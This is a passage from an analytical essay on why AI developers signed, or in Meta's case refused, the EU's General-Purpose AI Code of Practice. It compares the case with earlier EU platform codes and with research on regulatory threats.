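The state of the law is the most important difference, because it changes what cooperation can achieve. But the difficulty of observing results could matter more as enforcement goes on. An official can count how many posts a platform removed within an hour, but it is much harder to check compliance with Commitment 8 of the Code, under which signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture" and give the people responsible for risk enough money, staff, information and computing power. DG CNECT needed a full legal analysis to establish how companies should interpret it. If developers concentrate on what others can count, they are likely to neglect measures like these.

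American politics changed more completely. At a hearing in autumn 2017, Senator Dianne Feinstein told the platforms they had to act against the misuse of their services, "or we will". She was talking about disinformation, but a company that resisted Brussels that year could not expect much sympathy from senators like her. By 2025 the US government was openly attacking European rules. Most large American developers signed the Code anyway, which suggests political support at home was not enough to make refusal attractive.

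### Did developers sign what they already did?

On this view, developers signed the Code because it described their existing practice, and the law had little to do with their decision. OpenAI and Anthropic gave roughly this reason for signing. If they were right, the Commission could have got many of the same signatures without the AI Act.

The White House commitments lend the idea some support. The seven companies that joined first scored an average of 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's practices fitted the commitments better. The four highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, all later signed the EU's Code.

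Yet the same scores make Meta's refusal to sign the Code harder to explain. Meta scored 67 percent, the same as Amazon and well above IBM's 53 percent, and both of those companies signed. The American commitments cover different ground from the Code, so the comparison is rough. Still, the scores do not suggest that Meta refused because it would have had to make unusually large changes to comply.

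The companies had already made promises in their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from across the group would have reached 54 percent.

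Low scores against criteria borrowed from nuclear power do not mean that a company falls short of the Code. But some of the weakest areas are ones that the Code covers:

- Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, while signatories must assign someone to check independently that their risk management works.
- Most scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had identified before, while signatories must follow a structured process to look for further systemic risks.

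Cohere signed the whole Code despite having the thinnest framework of the twelve. It may not have a model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, but if it does, it has committed to a lot of new work.

Many of the frameworks were also new, so for several companies "existing practice" was barely older than the Code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, and more than half of these frameworks had appeared that year. The Code was not the only reason for them, because developers had promised such frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

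The explanation is therefore about half right. Leading developers already had safety frameworks, which made signing easier, but the frameworks omitted some of what the Code requires or covered it only in outline. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standard external audits.

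Signing the Code could matter even for a company that changed nothing at first. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without clearly explaining why. A signatory can still revise its framework, but it has to keep to the Code's measures or withdraw from the Code, and people would notice a withdrawal. The Code may do more to stop developers from abandoning good practices than to make them adopt new ones, but it will take several years to find out.

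Another explanation is that developers signed to reassure European customers. This fits both Microsoft, which has many business customers and signed, and Meta, which has fewer and refused. It explains who signed and who refused better than existing practice does, although no company has shown how much business the Code brought in.

### When threats of regulation work

Researchers have found that threats from officials have worked in many industries. Álvarez Ugarte cites cases involving American pension funds and electricity prices, hedge funds, and Swedish textile companies that agreed to use fewer harmful chemicals. Studies of environmental and financial regulation in the United States found that companies were more likely to adopt voluntary schemes when officials pressured them.

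A threat of legislation works only if companies believe that officials mean it and that the law has a good chance of passing. Steps towards a law, such as an inquiry or a formal consultation, make both more believable. The Commission had met these conditions by early 2018, with a public date for its review, a formal recommendation, and requests for action from Parliament and national leaders. The large platforms' efforts that year are about what one would expect from this research.

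A threat to legislate also implies a promise not to legislate if companies do as officials ask. The large platforms still faced a law, and Google and Microsoft may have learned from this that good behaviour does not earn an exemption.

A credible threat of legislation does not guarantee success, however. Meyer (2012), in *Political contestation in the shadow of hierarchy*, studied the transport industry's attempt to agree on standards for moving goods between different forms of transport. The Commission threatened to legislate, and companies found the threat very credible, but the industry's process began to fail immediately afterwards. Meyer argues that this happened because the threat opened a technical process to political disputes. The AI Code also faced political disputes, over copyright, discrimination and American objections. It may have survived partly because independent experts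 drafted it, so companies that disagreed with one another could not block the text.

Platforms may also have been unusually easy to threaten. Álvarez Ugarte points out that their exemption from liability for users' posts gives governments something valuable to take away. AI developers have no equivalent protection for what their models produce. The closest thing is probably the EU copyright exception they rely on for training. Developers would have a lot to lose if lawmakers narrowed it, but the Commission did not threaten this to get the Code signed.

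The research most relevant to the Code found that, in environmental policy, a record of serious enforcement made companies more willing to join voluntary schemes that go beyond the law. The late rush to publish training-data summaries is consistent with this, though those were compulsory. If the pattern holds for AI, the Commission's first decisions against developers could lead more of them to sign the Code than further appeals would.

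Scholars disagree about whether regulators should govern by threat. The American law professor Tim Wu has defended the practice for fast-changing industries, where regulators may otherwise write bad rules or none at all. Brito (2014) replied that Wu's argument was wrong and dangerous. AI seems to be the kind of industry Wu had in mind, but the AI episode can't settle their argument because the EU wrote broad duties first and left the details to a code.

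### Does finishing the Code on time prove the incentives right?

Peukert, one of the Code's chairs, thinks the record on terrorist content does predict how AI developers behave. The Code was ready just before the legal duties began, which he regards as proof that the AI Act sets the right incentives for this kind of rule-making. He believes the Commission's power to write its own rules gave developers a strong reason to take part.

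The timing is consistent with Peukert's view, but companies also agreed to the 2016 hate speech code and the first disinformation code of 2018, and neither had legal duties or a fallback behind it. Completion of the General-Purpose AI Code is therefore weak evidence that the incentives he praises made the difference. That Code also missed its first deadline.

A code can be finished on time and still achieve little. The incentives were meant to make developers comply with the Act, and the late training-data summaries show that compliance did not follow automatically. The developers' behaviour suggests that the incentives were strong enough to get them to sign the code but, until fines became possible, too weak to get them to comply fully.

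Peukert also counts it as a success that the AI Office used the same method for its code on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed that code by 31 July 2026, according to Xinhua. It is open to publishers of AI content as well as developers, so one would expect it to have more signatories than the general-purpose Code. Meta signed it after refusing the general-purpose Code. The legal design was much the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The content of the commitments probably explains it, and a theory about incentives leaves that out.

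### How little two episodes can show

The two episodes differ in at least six important ways, so almost any difference in how the companies behave has several possible explanations, and two cases are too few to distinguish between them. If AI developers keep their promises better than the platforms did, for example, that could be because the duties were already law, because there were fewer companies to supervise, or because experts had written clearer commitments.

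The two episodes are not independent. The Commission, Google, Microsoft and Meta took part in both and could learn from the first. The EU's lawmakers had also seen a decade of platform codes before they put codes of practice into the AI Act. Some of the similarities may therefore exist because people copied what they knew, and some of the differences because they were trying to avoid earlier mistakes.

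Hindsight makes the predictions look better than they are. By December 2026 it was easy to pick features of the platform record that matched what AI developers had already done. Someone writing in June 2025 might well have wrongly predicted that Meta would sign, because it had joined the Commission's schemes for platforms.

Much of the relevant evidence is also private. Álvarez Ugarte examined 92 events from 2021, described by an American court in a case about government pressure on platforms, to see how much of this pressure the public can observe. Of these, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, and most became known only because of the lawsuit. There is no comparable record of what the Commission told the platforms before 2018. The chairs of the AI Code have promised confidentiality, so for now it is hard to check what persuaded developers to accept the text.
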